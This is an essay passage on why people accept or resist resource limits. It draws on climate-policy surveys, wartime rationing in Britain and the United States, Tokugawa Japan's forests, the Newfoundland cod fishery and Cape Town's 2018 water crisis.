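Surveys disagree about how much people's support for a limit on their own country depends on what other countries do. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) found that most people wanted their country to act on climate change regardless of what others did. In a 2009 poll in the United States and 12 European countries, 79% wanted their country to do as much as possible even if others did less, and 21% wanted it to do only as much as others. In a World Bank poll in 16 countries, an average of 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached a climate agreement at a summit in Copenhagen.

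Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans how the United States should change its use of fossil fuels in five situations, from a large increase by most other countries to a large cut. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 if other countries made no change, 64 if they made small cuts and more than 70 if they made large ones. It was also about 53 if other countries used more.

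Among individual respondents, 55% gave the same answer every time and 23% consistently followed the other countries. Another 5% did the opposite, for example by wanting bigger American cuts to make up for increases elsewhere. The sample contained twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but similar shares of each party gave the same answer every time.

Many respondents did want to punish polluting countries with economic sanctions or public criticism, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty. This offers some hope of solving Barrett's problem, since a threat to punish free-riders is more believable if voters support it. But respondents could support sanctions in a survey without facing the higher prices that sanctions could cause at home.

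Most of these questions didn't mention a price either. People who expected higher energy prices were at least as willing to have their country act alone as people who didn't, but expecting a higher bill is different from being told a specific amount.

In *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) showed 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary climate treaties and asked which they preferred. A computer chose each treaty's features at random, including a specific cost to the average household, how many countries joined and what happened to those that missed their targets.

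In an experiment that asked people to choose between pairs of treaties, they were about 20% more likely to choose a treaty if 80 countries joined instead of 20, and another 10% more likely if 160 did. They were about 20% less likely to choose it if it cost households an extra 0.5% of national income, so increasing membership from 20 to 80 countries roughly offset that cost. People also preferred treaties with independent monitors and small penalties for missing targets. Because they had to choose one treaty from each pair, the experiment can't show whether they would have refused to act without a treaty.

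Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, tested this more directly with 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain. Half were asked about a carbon tax in their own country alone, and half about the same tax if other major economies adopted one too. Support was 53% in the first group and 59% in the second. The difference is small, but it could matter politically.

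People may prefer joint action because they think it will achieve more, but some probably also think it fairer when others pay. When respondents read that the tax would prevent only a few of the harms of climate change, support was almost the same whether or not other countries joined. When they read that it would prevent most of the harms, joint action raised support from 57% to 62%. This difference should have disappeared if people cared about other countries only because more members make a tax more effective.

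A second experiment, which included Americans, measured how much this sense of fairness affects support. Very high household costs reduced support for a climate policy by 25 percentage points when other countries paid very little, and by 21 points when other countries also paid very high costs. Knowing that others were making the same sacrifice therefore reduced the loss by only 4 points. An agreement that binds other countries can help a government win a close vote, but making the limit cheaper would usually help more.

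## Wartime rationing in Britain and the United States

Most of the climate surveys were about sacrifices people had not yet made, but in 1942 the British government asked people about one they were making every week. Food rationing in Britain began in January 1940 and ended in July 1954, after more than five years of war and nine of peace. Few people objected to it during the war, but by 1951 discontent with it had helped bring down a government. The United States also rationed food during the war, but evasion was more common there and rationing ended sooner.

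### How British rationing worked

When the war began, Britain imported half its meat, 70% of its cheese and sugar, and 90% of its cereals and fats. The government had set up a committee under William Beveridge in 1936 to plan wartime rationing (Krznaric, 2007, *Food coupons and bald mountains*). By the time Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, officials had printed 50 million ration books.

Britain began rationing butter, sugar, bacon and ham in January 1940, and had added tea, cooking fats, preserves and cheese by 1941. Most people could buy the same amount of each, though some groups, such as pregnant women, got more. Customers registered with one shop, and the Ministry of Food supplied each shop according to how many had registered, which left the shopkeeper little to sell to anyone else. Nobody could legally sell or barter their ration. Bread and potatoes stayed unrationed and the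 government subsidised them, so people who were still hungry could fill up on those.

At first rationing did not cover foods such as tinned goods, rice, dried fruit and biscuits. Wealthy people bought them up, which caused so much anger in the hungry winter of 1940–41 that the public demanded more rationing. In 1941 the government began giving everyone a regular allowance of points to spend on these foods.

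Suppose everyone gets 20 points a month, a tin of salmon takes 10 points and a packet of biscuits takes 2. If shops keep running out of salmon, the Ministry can raise it to 16 points, and some people will buy biscuits instead. Point values work much like prices, except that a rich person has no more points to spend than a poor one.

### What the Wartime Social Survey found

The British government's own polling unit, the Wartime Social Survey, interviewed people on behalf of ministries. Its summary *Attitudes to Rationing* reports that all 4,577 people interviewed in early 1942 approved of rationing in principle, mainly because they thought it was fair.

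That result probably overstates approval. Two of the unit's surveys from June and July 1942 had samples of 2,047 and 2,530, which add up to 4,577, and the complaints listed in the summary match those in the surveys. Neither survey found unanimous approval.

The Wartime Social Survey's *Food Rationing (i)* asked 2,047 people what they thought about food rationing and recorded their words. Some 54% approved of the idea, 27% said only that they had enough or could manage, and 14% were dissatisfied. Most of the dissatisfied wanted more food, and only 4% of the whole sample called rationing unfair. The Survey's *Food Schemes (ii)* asked 2,530 housewives about seven food schemes by name, and 91% approved of rationing while 4% disapproved. The summary seems to count everyone who did not attack the principle as a supporter.

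Much of the gap between 54% and 91% comes from the wording of the questions. When asked an open question about rationing, many people talked about whether they were getting enough to eat. Among housewives in the smaller survey, 55% approved of the idea and another 30% said they were satisfied or could manage, for a total of 85%, which is close to 91%. Disapproval of 4% is very low for a limit that had restricted people's meals for two and a half years.

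Fairness was the main reason for this approval, as it is for climate policies. Of the 2,530 housewives, 63% said they approved because everyone got a fair share, while 24% called rationing necessary or the best possible arrangement. But equal rations were harder on some people than others. In factories and shipyards with heavy work, 30% of people were dissatisfied, compared with 7% of professionals and managers.

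The housewives liked some schemes much less than others:

| Scheme | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Rationing | 91% | 4% |
| Points rationing | 86% | 7% |
| Price control | 80% | 6% |
| National and priority milk | 77% | 8% |
| National wheatmeal bread | 52% | 35% |
| Oranges sold first to families with children under five | 47% | 39% |

The Survey's researchers noticed that the orange scheme was the only one without clear, watertight regulations. This may explain why even 24% of housewives with children under five disapproved of it. But most critics said other people should have a share too, and disapproval was highest, at 47%, among housewives with children aged 5 to 14. An earlier inquiry by the Wartime Social Survey estimated that including older children would raise approval to 75% among poorer families. Housewives did accept some exceptions to equal shares. For example, 69%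 of those without children approved of the milk scheme. They may have thought young children and invalids needed milk more than toddlers needed oranges.

People were much less keen on rationing fuel. In May 1942, while the government was considering a scheme, the Wartime Social Survey's *Fuel Rationing* found that 54% approved and 35% disapproved. Of the 106 miners surveyed, 60% disapproved. The most common objection was that people did not waste fuel and should use their own judgement. Others said that the country had plenty of coal if miners went back to the pits, or that rationing would be unfair because houses differed.

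Britons accepted food rationing, but fuel rationing met opposition during the same war, so the threat of war alone can't explain why they accepted limits on food. One possible reason for the difference is that fuel rationing was still only a proposal, and Granulo and colleagues found that people resist a policy more before it begins. Rationing fuel would also have limited what people did at home, as did the room temperature rule that many Germans disliked. Conservative opposition kept coal off the ration, and the government asked people to save it voluntarily. By 1944 they were using a quarter less than before the war, though they may have had less coal to buy.

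Food rationing seems to have caused little control aversion. *Rationing and Climate Change Mitigation* (Wood, Lawlor and Freear, 2023) quotes an official report from May 1942 that described people in south-west England as unwilling to make voluntary sacrifices but apparently ready "to face compulsory sacrifices without undue grumbling". Wood and colleagues advocate rationing, and this is a single report on one region, but the attitude it describes is closer to that of Schelling's hockey players than to that of the Germans Schmelz and Bowles studied. This may be because shops enforced the ration at the counter, where customers could see that their neighbours faced the same limit.

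People could approve of rationing without wanting less food. When interviewers asked 2,665 people whether any rations could be cut to free space on ships, 62% said no and 20% said yes. A quarter wanted the government to ration more foods, but they mostly named fish, because they wanted it shared more fairly, and bread, because they thought people wasted it.

Housewives were also divided about keeping rationing after the war. The Wartime Social Survey's *Food Schemes (i)* reports that, of 2,944 interviewed, 49% wanted it to continue and 36% did not. Many of the 49% added that they thought it would be necessary for some time, so their answers may reflect what they expected as much as what they wanted. Far more, 82%, wanted to keep price control, which kept food affordable without limiting how much anyone could buy.

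### Whether people spoke freely

These figures call for some caution because the Survey belonged to the Ministry of Information, which also produced propaganda. Newspapers nicknamed its interviewers "Cooper's Snoopers" after the minister, Duff Cooper. An independent research institute initially sponsored the Survey but withdrew in September 1940, and Hansard's *War-time Social Survey* records members of Parliament asking why. According to the University of Sussex, almost all the staff resigned in August 1941 because they worried about the loss of independent scientific sponsorship. The food surveys described above all came after these resignations.

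Fewer than 1% of people refused to take part in the government's surveys, according to Research Live (2011). People may have agreed because they trusted the interviewers, or because they did not like to turn away an official in wartime. But *People who write to us are the people who don't like us*, a history of a government health survey that began in 1943, describes participants who misled interviewers or withheld information.

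The best evidence that people spoke freely is how much they criticised. The housewives who praised rationing told the same interviewers that they disliked the bread and the orange scheme, and most miners opposed rationing the coal they dug. Even if politeness or patriotism had inflated every answer equally, rationing would still have been far more popular than the orange scheme, so the differences between schemes are more trustworthy than the 91% itself. But people may have found it harder to criticise rationing, which they associated with the war effort, than the orange scheme.

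The government's own survey found professionals and clerical workers happier with rationing than manual workers. A poll by the independent British Institute of Public Opinion offers a partial check on this. In November 1942 it asked people about food, fuel, petrol and transport, and the Home Intelligence Division's *Results of a survey by the British Institute of Public Opinion* notes that richer people were more satisfied than poorer people on all four. This is surprising, because the poor ate better during the war than in the 1930s, while middle-class diets got worse. Support for rationing evidently did not just reflect who gained from it.

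### Black markets in Britain

Public approval of rationing is weak evidence of compliance, because people were unlikely to tell a government interviewer about meat they had bought under the counter. *Austerity in Britain* (Singleton, 2000), a review of the historian Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska's book of the same title, reports that officials in the 1940s suspected 90% of people who claimed to have lost their ration books were lying. They usually issued new ones anyway because they could not prove it. People condemned the black market but still used it. Singleton's grandfather, a stonemason, supplied farmers with headstones and took part of his payment in fresh meat.

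In the year to August 1942, the Ministry of Food won 26,403 convictions, most of which led to small fines, yet rationing survived. Roodhouse (2013), in *Black Market Britain, 1939-1955*, argues that evasion was widespread but Britons restrained themselves, typically getting "a little extra on the side". If many people take an extra chop now and then, others still get their ration, but rationing would have failed if shops had sold most of their meat to the highest bidder.

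Britain's wartime public cheated more on petrol rationing, where the system made cheating easy. The government issued too many coupons for lorries and other commercial vehicles, whose owners sold the spare ones to garages and private motorists, and it enforced the rules poorly.

### Rationing in the United States

Americans gave up much less than the British. Civilian consumption rose by 22% during the war, while in Britain it fell from 87% of national spending in 1938 to 55% in 1943. Officials in Washington feared inflation more than hunger. The Office of Price Administration (OPA), which ran rationing and price controls, had made few preparations before the country entered the war, but within 16 months it had 13 major rationing programmes. Many Americans doubted that these were necessary. The head of one programme wrote in 1945 that Americans had found it hard to believe the shortages were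 genuine.

The Office of Price Administration (OPA) relied on volunteers much more than the British did. About 250,000 of them worked with 5,525 local boards and checked prices in neighbourhood shops. Under the agency's *OPA Food Guide for Retailers* (1944), a volunteer was usually the first to deal with a shop that broke the rules. By 1945, 7% of women shoppers said they had reported a price violation. This resembles the monitoring by users that Ostrom recommended, and shows that many consumers wanted the controls to work. Consumer prices rose by less than 2% between 1943 and 1945, although higher taxes and compulsory saving also helped to hold them down.

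The volunteers could monitor shops but not the earlier stages of the supply chain. According to the Heinz History Center, large meat suppliers could get higher prices from the government for military orders, so they sold less to civilians. Smaller operators slaughtered animals secretly and sold the meat illegally. By one estimate, 40% of American meat was sold on the black market in mid-1944. The Independent Institute, a free-market research group, cites figures suggesting that the authorities charged one in fifteen businesses with illegal transactions and warned one in five. All such figures are rough, because illegal traders keep few records.

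American business also fought the controls politically, while British business largely accepted them. Textile companies forced the OPA to drop a plan to ration their products. Rockoff, in *The Response of the Giant Corporations to Wage and Price Controls*, found that big companies still complied fairly well, but only because other constraints limited what they could do. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who ran the price controls, thought a few large firms were easier to regulate than many small ones.

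Although millions of shoppers supported price controls, a few large suppliers could also make them unbearable by withholding goods, as the meat packers did in 1946. Members of Congress who represented ranchers and other producers were already trying to strip the OPA of its powers. The packers cut slaughtering by 80%, and meat almost disappeared from the shops. After price ceilings on meat lapsed and then returned, Time reported that about two-thirds of New York City's butcher shops had closed and that some black marketeers told OPA agents to "scram". The government soon gave up the controls, although prices were still under pressure.

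*Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Mills and Rockoff, 1987) found less evasion in Britain and concluded that the most important reason was Britain's tighter control of its economy. The British government regulated every stage of production, limited the range of products and spent relatively more on enforcement. Weaker public spirit in America is a less convincing explanation, because both countries first tried to control prices mainly through voluntary compliance, and both attempts failed.

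### Why British acceptance declined after 1945

Rationing was safe from repeal during the war because the main parties governed together and Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945. Labour won the 1945 election in a landslide after promising to keep wartime controls. Wood and colleagues take this as evidence that the public still accepted rationing. But voters also wanted houses, jobs and better social services, and they did not know that rationing was about to become stricter.

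In July 1946 the British government rationed bread, which it had never done during the war, and the following year it restricted potatoes. According to British Food in America's *Portman Pudding & Snoek Piquant*, food rations in 1948 were substantially lower than at any time in the war. Edith Summerskill, the junior food minister, told Parliament that flour deliveries per person were only 6% lower than in the year before bread rationing began (Hansard, 1948). But unlimited bread had been the guarantee that nobody would go hungry, and rationing removed that guarantee a year after the war ended.

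The reasons for rationing had also become less convincing. Ministers pointed to a world food crisis, a shortage of dollars and the need to feed Germany, but most people could not understand why the government could not at least relax the rules. Singleton doubts that such severe rationing was necessary, since Britain kept spending scarce dollars on American tobacco, which it did not ration. Housewives bore most of the burden. They did the queuing and cooking and often gave some of their own rations to their families, while many men could get extra meals at works canteens.

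The Conservatives took advantage of this discontent. Zweiniger-Bargielowska (1994), in *Rationing, austerity and the Conservative party recovery after 1945*, argues that from 1946 they worked to build a coalition of people fed up with austerity, rationing and controls, rather than simply waiting for voters to tire of Labour. In a poll reported by the Otago Daily Times (1947), 52% of housewives named food as their most urgent problem. When asked which party would handle it best, 39% of respondents chose the Conservatives and 34% Labour. The Conservatives won the 1951 election.

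Rationing was one of several causes of that result. The public as a whole had not turned against Labour, which won slightly more votes than the Conservatives in 1951 but fewer seats. A small group of discontented voters could therefore decide the election, even if most people still tolerated rationing. The new government took almost three years to end food rationing completely. When it did, a Conservative text reproduced in Bodleian Libraries' *On this day in 1954* (2011) called the occasion a "Victory Day" for housewives.

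Wood and colleagues argue that people were celebrating the end of scarcity rather than the end of rationing, because they had welcomed rationing as long as food was short. That is partly true, but voters after the war could not easily separate scarcity from rationing. If a government decides how much food to import, people can blame it for the shortage as well as for the rationing.

Krznaric thinks people accepted wartime rationing partly because they could see an end to it. They expected it to end some time after victory, although nobody in 1942 knew when the war would finish, so they had no fixed end date like the one in Stockholm's trial. Once victory had come and rations were shrinking, they had neither a date nor an event to wait for.

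### Which conditions the comparison can tell apart

Several conditions could explain why rationing worked better in wartime Britain than in the other two cases:

| Condition | Britain in the war | Britain after 1945 | United States in the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| External threat | Close | Gone | Distant |
| Equal shares | Yes, for basic foods | Yes, for basic foods | Yes for rationed foods, but undermined by illegal sales |
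| Guaranteed minimum | Unlimited bread and potatoes | Weaker, with bread rationed until 1948 | Little need for one |
| Expected end | After victory | Unclear | After victory |
| Preparation | From 1936 | System already running | Little |
| Enforcement | Strong for food, weak for petrol | System still in place | Weaker |

In Britain, the threat, the expected end to rationing and the guarantee of bread all disappeared within about fourteen months of victory in Europe, and party conflict returned in the same period. The comparison can't show which of these losses mattered most. But people still got equal shares and the Ministry still ran the system, so those conditions were not enough to keep rationing popular.

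Comparing Britain with the United States is similarly difficult because Britain had a closer threat, better preparation and stronger enforcement, and their effects are hard to separate. Within Britain, motorists faced the same threat as shoppers but cheated more where petrol controls were weak, which supports Mills and Rockoff's view that enforcement had a large effect on compliance. This comparison can't explain why people approved of food rationing so much more than fuel rationing.

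Where acceptance of rationing was weak, people often doubted the shortage. Some opponents of fuel rationing thought Britain had plenty of coal, many Americans did not believe in shortages during a boom, and British housewives after the war could not see why peace had brought smaller rations. In wartime Britain, people could believe in the danger before it arrived because many remembered the queues, rising prices and black markets of the First World War.

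Preparation allowed Britain to start rationing within four months of the outbreak of war, but it can't by itself explain why people accepted rationing. Planning began in 1936, three years before the war, but nobody had to eat less then. The planning shortened the delay between the outbreak of war and rationing, but it didn't make people accept limits any sooner. That was enough for Britain, which still had time to protect its food supply after the war had begun. It would not be enough against a danger that became irreversible before most people believed in it.

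## Forests, fisheries and city water under natural limits

Forests, fish stocks and reservoirs run down gradually, and people may not agree that they are running out until little is left. Japan stripped many of its hillsides in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and later regrew its forests. Newfoundland lost its cod fishery for 32 years. In early 2018 Cape Town was preparing to shut off most of its taps, but never had to. Whether each place accepted a limit in time depended on when people learned of the depletion, how long the remedy took to work and how long the resource could last.

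### Logging bans and tree planting in Tokugawa Japan

Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1600 to 1868, Japan used wood for nearly all its buildings and much of its fuel. Between 1570 and 1670, builders of castles, temples and fast-growing towns cut down much of the old forest on the three main islands, and farmers cleared more. The shoguns allowed almost no foreign trade, so Japan could not import timber. In *The Green Archipelago*, the historian Conrad Totman argues that the country was heading for ecological disaster until the late 1600s.

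Krznaric describes how governments in Japan began restricting logging around 1630 and were trying to limit the use of forests nationwide by the 1660s. A fire in Edo, now Tokyo, killed about 100,000 people in 1657 and may have alerted the governments to the timber shortage. Rebuilding even half of the commoners' houses would have taken some 2,500 hectares of prime forest.

Officials closed some forests to let them regrow. Elsewhere they limited how much timber people could take and which trees they could fell, sometimes even in a villager's front yard. They also rationed wood by specifying the number and size of pieces that could go into a bridge or boat. Unlike British food rations, these limits were deliberately unequal. Peasants could not build with certain precious woods, while people of higher rank could have larger houses made of scarcer timber.

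The bans did little to restore the forests. Officials enforced them poorly, villagers demanded their customary access, and the governments that issued the bans kept felling trees for their own buildings and for revenue. Krznaric concludes that the bans mainly "bought time" until people began planting trees on a large scale.

That happened from about 1760. Loggers had taken most of the timber from the shogun's forests in the Hida region by the 1740s, and officials there ordered villagers to plant trees. By the 1850s the officials were paying villagers to plant about 100,000 seedlings a year. By then, farmers, village headmen and travelling scholars had written manuals on raising seedlings and matching trees to soils.

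A planted tree took about fifty years to reach harvestable size. As long as many people had rights to the same woodland, nobody who planted trees could be sure of getting the timber. New arrangements gave each plot a main user. Some villages divided common land among households. Elsewhere, villagers planted a plot and sold the future timber to a merchant, or planted on government land for a share of the harvest. Scarcity had also raised the price of timber, so planting could be profitable.

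It is hard to tell how far villagers accepted the limits. Nobody surveyed their opinions, and they could not vote the rules out, so the rules' survival is weak evidence that people wanted them. Krznaric writes that villagers frequently opposed the felling limits, but also that the authoritarian system let rulers introduce new laws without significant opposition. Both could be true if villagers broke the rules and argued over access but did not rebel. Some of the planting was forced, unpaid labour. The best evidence of acceptance is that some villages chose to limit logging on their own common land, much like the groups Ostrom studied, and that some villagers planted trees under contract.

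The logging bans may have both preserved Japan's forests until planting began and helped with the planting itself. To administer the bans, officials surveyed woodlands and recorded timber use, which could later have helped them decide where to plant. But there is no similar country without bans to compare Japan with. Japan's climate and terrain let trees regrow quickly, so the forests might have lasted until the planting began even without the bans.

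Japan's rulers knew about the shortage by the 1660s. Systematic planting started about a century later, and the first trees took another fifty years to mature. This slow response could work only because the point of no return, perhaps the loss of too much soil to erosion, was at least 150 years away. Krznaric thinks the forests were stable by the mid-nineteenth century. EcoTipping Points, a project that collects environmental success stories, also relies on Totman but says reforestation was not complete until the 1920s.

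### Warnings and quotas in the Newfoundland cod fishery

Newfoundland had much less time. According to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a briefing for Canada's Parliament, boats caught about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year for a century before 1950 without any obvious decline in the stock. Catches rose to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, as European trawlers fished the spawning grounds, then fell to less than a fifth of that by 1978. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. It later aimed to set annual quotas at about 16% of the fishable stock.

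Scientists believed that the stock was recovering well, and in 1982 a government task force projected that Canada's quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Investors borrowed heavily to pay for boats and processing plants. But inshore fishers, who worked from small boats near the coast, caught less each year from 1983 to 1986 and increasingly doubted the official view. These are the quotas and catches in thousands of tonnes:

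| Year | Quota | Total catch | Inshore catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 230 | 230 | 113 |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 | 98 |
| 1986 | 266 | 251 | 72 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 | 101 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 | 103 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 | 113 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 | 60 |

The inshore fishers were right to worry. By late 1988, better methods and more data showed that boats had been killing cod at double the intended rate or more since 1977. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, blamed unreliable data and overconfident scientists. One measure they used, the amount of cod commercial boats caught for a given effort, can stay high while a stock shrinks if boats get better equipment and fish where the cod gather to spawn.

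In January 1989 government scientists advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000, partly to "minimize job losses", and expected the stock to stay about the same size. A year later, the Harris review recommended cutting the share of fish caught each year, in rough terms from a third to less than a quarter immediately and to a sixth as soon as possible. The minister accepted the review's basic principles but refused to reduce the 1990 quota further because of the hardship it would cause.

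By 1991 the quota no longer limited the fishery as a whole, because the boats could not find enough cod to fill it. In June 1992 an international group of scientists confirmed that the stock was at or near its lowest recorded level. The weight of spawning cod had fallen in four years from about 400,000 tonnes to between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes. On 2 July the government closed the fishery for two years and offered emergency payments to about 19,000 fishers and plant workers.

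If all boats had kept to a combined 125,000 tonnes a year from 1989 to 1991, they would have taken 247,000 tonnes less than they did. That is more than twice the weight of the spawning cod left in 1992, though some of the spared fish would have been too young to spawn and others would have died anyway. According to the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), deaths from causes other than fishing also rose steeply in the early 1990s. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, had collapsed. An earlier cut would probably have left more cod in the sea, but it might not have prevented the cod stock from collapsing.

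### Why uncertainty favoured delay

A lower quota would have put people out of work immediately, while its benefits depended on estimates that scientists had just revised drastically. The new estimates of the stock's decline could be wrong, as the earlier estimates of its growth seemed to have been. Even the Harris review, which called for urgent cuts, found no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

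An unnecessary cut in the catch would have cost fishers some income for a year or two, and they could have caught many of the spared fish later. Failing to make a necessary cut was much worse, because it contributed to a closure that lasted 32 years. This was a good reason to cut early despite the uncertainty, but fishers could more easily blame the minister for layoffs in 1989 than for a collapse that had not happened yet.

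Earlier decisions made restraint even harder. Harris warned that everyone with a fishing licence expected to catch enough fish to make a living, and that every new boat and loan added to the pressure for larger catches. The optimistic forecasts of the early 1980s had encouraged investments that only large quotas could repay, which is a small-scale example of Collingridge's entrenchment.

Canada and the European Community also disagreed about who should hold back. Between 3% and 5% of the stock was usually outside Canada's zone, where European boats kept catching cod despite an international moratorium. The Community argued that it was unreasonable to ban fishing there while Canadians fished the same stock inside the zone. Canadians widely blamed foreign boats for the decline. In September 1992, two months after Canada closed its own fishery, the Community agreed for the first time not to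 fish northern cod outside the zone the following year. Canada's closure may have persuaded it, but European boats were also finding few cod by then.

### The cod fishery since it reopened

The closure was planned for two years but lasted three decades longer, although small inshore fisheries operated in most of those years. The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, and raised it to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* gives 70% of the quota to inshore boats and 19% to the largest offshore ones. In 1986, offshore boats, including foreign ones, took 71% of the catch.

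The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat estimates that the stock had 542,000 tonnes of spawning cod at the start of 2026, and gives a 70% chance that it is in the "healthy zone". But scientists have lowered the benchmarks that define this zone, and they warn that the stock's status has improved more than the amount of fish alone would justify. The government lifted the moratorium in 2024 after one such revision.

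Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, wanted the total catch to stay at the 42,867 tonnes authorised for 2025. At that level, the official projections give a 36% chance that the spawning stock will shrink by 2029. The chance rises to 44% if boats take about 64,000 tonnes a year, which is close to what the new quota and recreational fishing could total. Recreational fishing adds to the uncertainty because nobody measures its catch directly, and the government has just extended it to seven days a week.

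### Why fishers keep or break rules

Stricter quotas work only if fishers keep to them, and fishers have good reasons to cheat. Kuperan and Sutinen, in *Blue Water Crime* (1998), report that the chance of getting caught for breaking a fishing rule is typically below 1%. Yet between 50% and 90% of fishers normally comply.

To find out why, they interviewed 318 trawler fishers in Malaysia, where a rule banned trawling within five miles of the coast. About 75% had fished in the banned zone at least once that year. Fishers were more likely to do so if they could earn much more there than offshore, if they thought many others were breaking the rule, and if they scored low on a test of moral reasoning. Those who thought they would probably be caught and convicted fished there on fewer days, but were not clearly more likely to avoid the zone entirely.

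Terengganu and Perak, two of the four states in the study, differed sharply. In Terengganu, an hour's trawling in the banned zone brought in about ten times as much as an hour offshore. Fishers there thought 76% of others broke the rule, and they spent an average of 102 days a year in the zone. In Perak, where trawling in the zone brought in only about 30% more, fishers thought 23% of others broke the rule, and they spent an average of 21 days a year in the zone. Fishers may cheat because others do, as contingent consent would predict, but they may also overstate how many others cheat to excuse themselves.

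The evidence on legitimacy was mixed. Fishers who felt that the authorities considered their views broke the rule on fewer days, as Tyler's theory predicts. But those who thought the government was right to impose such rules broke them more often. Kuperan and Sutinen suggest that fishers who break a rule can sensibly support it, because they catch more when others obey it. Fishers' belief that the rule benefited everyone predicted compliance more consistently than their belief that the process was fair.

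*Blue Water Crime* relies on what fishers admitted, and over a third did not answer the question about fines. But *Regulatory Compliance in Lake Victoria Fisheries* (2010), a study of fishers in Tanzania, reached a similar conclusion. The threat of punishment mattered, but the study explained compliance much better when it also accounted for morality, pressure from other fishers and the rule's legitimacy.

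Kuperan and Sutinen still consider enforcement essential. In two New England shellfish fisheries, about 10% of fishers broke major rules frequently and openly. If they go unpunished, others may conclude that the rules are unfair or useless and stop complying too. But better compliance alone would not have saved northern cod, because the quotas allowed too much fishing.

### Cape Town before "Day Zero"

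Cape Town gets about 94% of its water from reservoirs, and after three years of poor rain they were less than 30% full in early 2018. If they fell to 13.5%, a point officials called Day Zero, the city planned to cut off large areas and have more than four million people queue for water at 200 collection points.

Cape Town tightened its water limits in stages. In November 2016 it banned garden hoses and car washing. It limited each person to 100 litres a day in June 2017 and 87 litres in July. In February 2018 it lowered the limit to 50 litres and suggested using 15 of them for showering. Average household use fell from 540 litres a day in January 2015 to 280 in January 2018, according to *Temporal case study of household behavioural response to Cape Town's "Day Zero"* (Booysen, Visser and Burger, 2018).

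Booysen and colleagues tracked daily water use in 16 homes with smart meters to try to work out which announcements made a difference. On 4 October 2017 the city published a disaster plan that mentioned water collection points, soldiers and the possible collapse of the whole system. A week later, amid alarm in newspapers and on social media, use dropped by about 100 litres a day per household and began a steady decline. They found no significant break in the trend when stricter rules began in September, or at the end of January, the day before the 50-litre limit took effect.

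The September rules may have backfired. They kept the limit of 87 litres per person, or about 10,500 litres a month for a family of four, but added a cap of 20,000 litres per household. Families already using less than 10,500 litres could take the new cap to mean they could use more, and use in the metered homes rose. On 25 October, the provincial premier and the national water minister said the taps would probably not run dry, and use soon stopped falling.

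Sixteen homes is a small sample, and most belonged to well-off people who were already careful with water. But a comparison of hot water use in 33 Cape Town homes and 54 homes in provinces without a drought showed much the same pattern. Cape Town's extra savings grew after the disaster plan, peaked in late January and shrank once the city postponed Day Zero. This makes a nationwide cause less likely.

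Brühl and Visser (2021), in *The Cape Town drought*, report savings of 14.3% in September 2017, when the city threatened to install devices that restrict the flow of water to households that broke the rules. Savings rose to 17.2% in October, with the disaster plan, and to between 20.1% and 24.3% when Day Zero seemed unavoidable. The September figure doesn't fit well with the rise in use that Booysen and colleagues found, perhaps because their sample was so small. At the last stage the city combined the threat of Day Zero with the 50-litre limit, much higher tariffs and lower water pressure, so the savings can't be attributed to any single measure. Lower pressure reduces use even when nobody decides to save water.

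Milder messages reduced water use much less. Letters sent in 2015 and 2016 encouraging households to save water cut use by about 1%, and warnings to heavy users in March 2017 cut it by 3%. In January 2018 the city also published an online map showing which households were keeping within the limits, but its effect is hard to isolate because the other measures were introduced at around the same time.

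Residents considered tariffs the least effective way to change behavior, according to ACDI, a climate research institute at the University of Cape Town. People may misjudge what influenced them, however. Many residents also thought tariffs unfair, because a rich household could keep using as much water as before if it paid the bill. Their complaint resembles British anger in 1940–41, when the wealthy bought up unrationed food.

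### Who saved water and whether it lasted

Well-off suburbs in Cape Town cut their water use by a larger percentage than poor ones. *How different Cape Town residential suburbs helped* used billing records from ten suburbs between January 2016 and October 2018. Use fell by 58% in higher-income suburbs, 59% in middle-income ones and 32% in lower-income ones. People in the lower-income suburbs also took longer to respond.

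A smaller percentage cut could still be a heavier burden. Richer households could stop filling pools and watering gardens, while many poor households already used little more than they needed. The limit was also harder on large households. In February 2018 the city capped each household at 6,000 litres a month, which gives each person 50 litres a day in a household of four but only 25 in a household of eight. The poorest households got some water free. The study leaves out informal settlements, so it misses many of the people who had least to spare.

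When the city relaxed the restrictions in mid-2018, water use rose first in the richer suburbs. The billing data end that October, too soon to show how much of the saving lasted. *After Day Zero*, an article by the consultancy DNA Economics, says that use has not fully returned to its old level.

Cape Town acted late but still in time, because people can cut their water use within days. In October 2017 the city expected to run out of water by March 2018, about five months later. Saving water also postponed that deadline. If a reservoir holds enough for 100 days and everyone halves their use, it will last 200 days, ignoring evaporation and the water farms use. The city had cut its demand by more than 55% before the first significant rain fell in April.

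### What people could see, measure and share

People in Cape Town could follow the danger through a single number, the level of the dams, and compare their own meter readings with the limit. Inshore fishers in Newfoundland saw their catches shrink while offshore boats caught more, so the two groups had different evidence about a stock that nobody could count. Japan's bare hillsides were plain to see, but the response was still slow. The damage spread gradually, and Krznaric thinks the delay was partly because few people feared that shortages would soon disrupt their lives.

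Cape Town also had a clear threshold because officials had chosen one. Barrett's theory predicts that people cooperate better when they know where the danger begins, and the 13.5% mark showed residents where that was, even though the reservoirs would still have held some water. In the 1980s, Canada had a target for the rate of fishing, but the minister could set a quota well above it. Canada now has an official minimum for the spawning stock, which gives fishers and ministers a clearer warning, but scientists have repeatedly lowered it.
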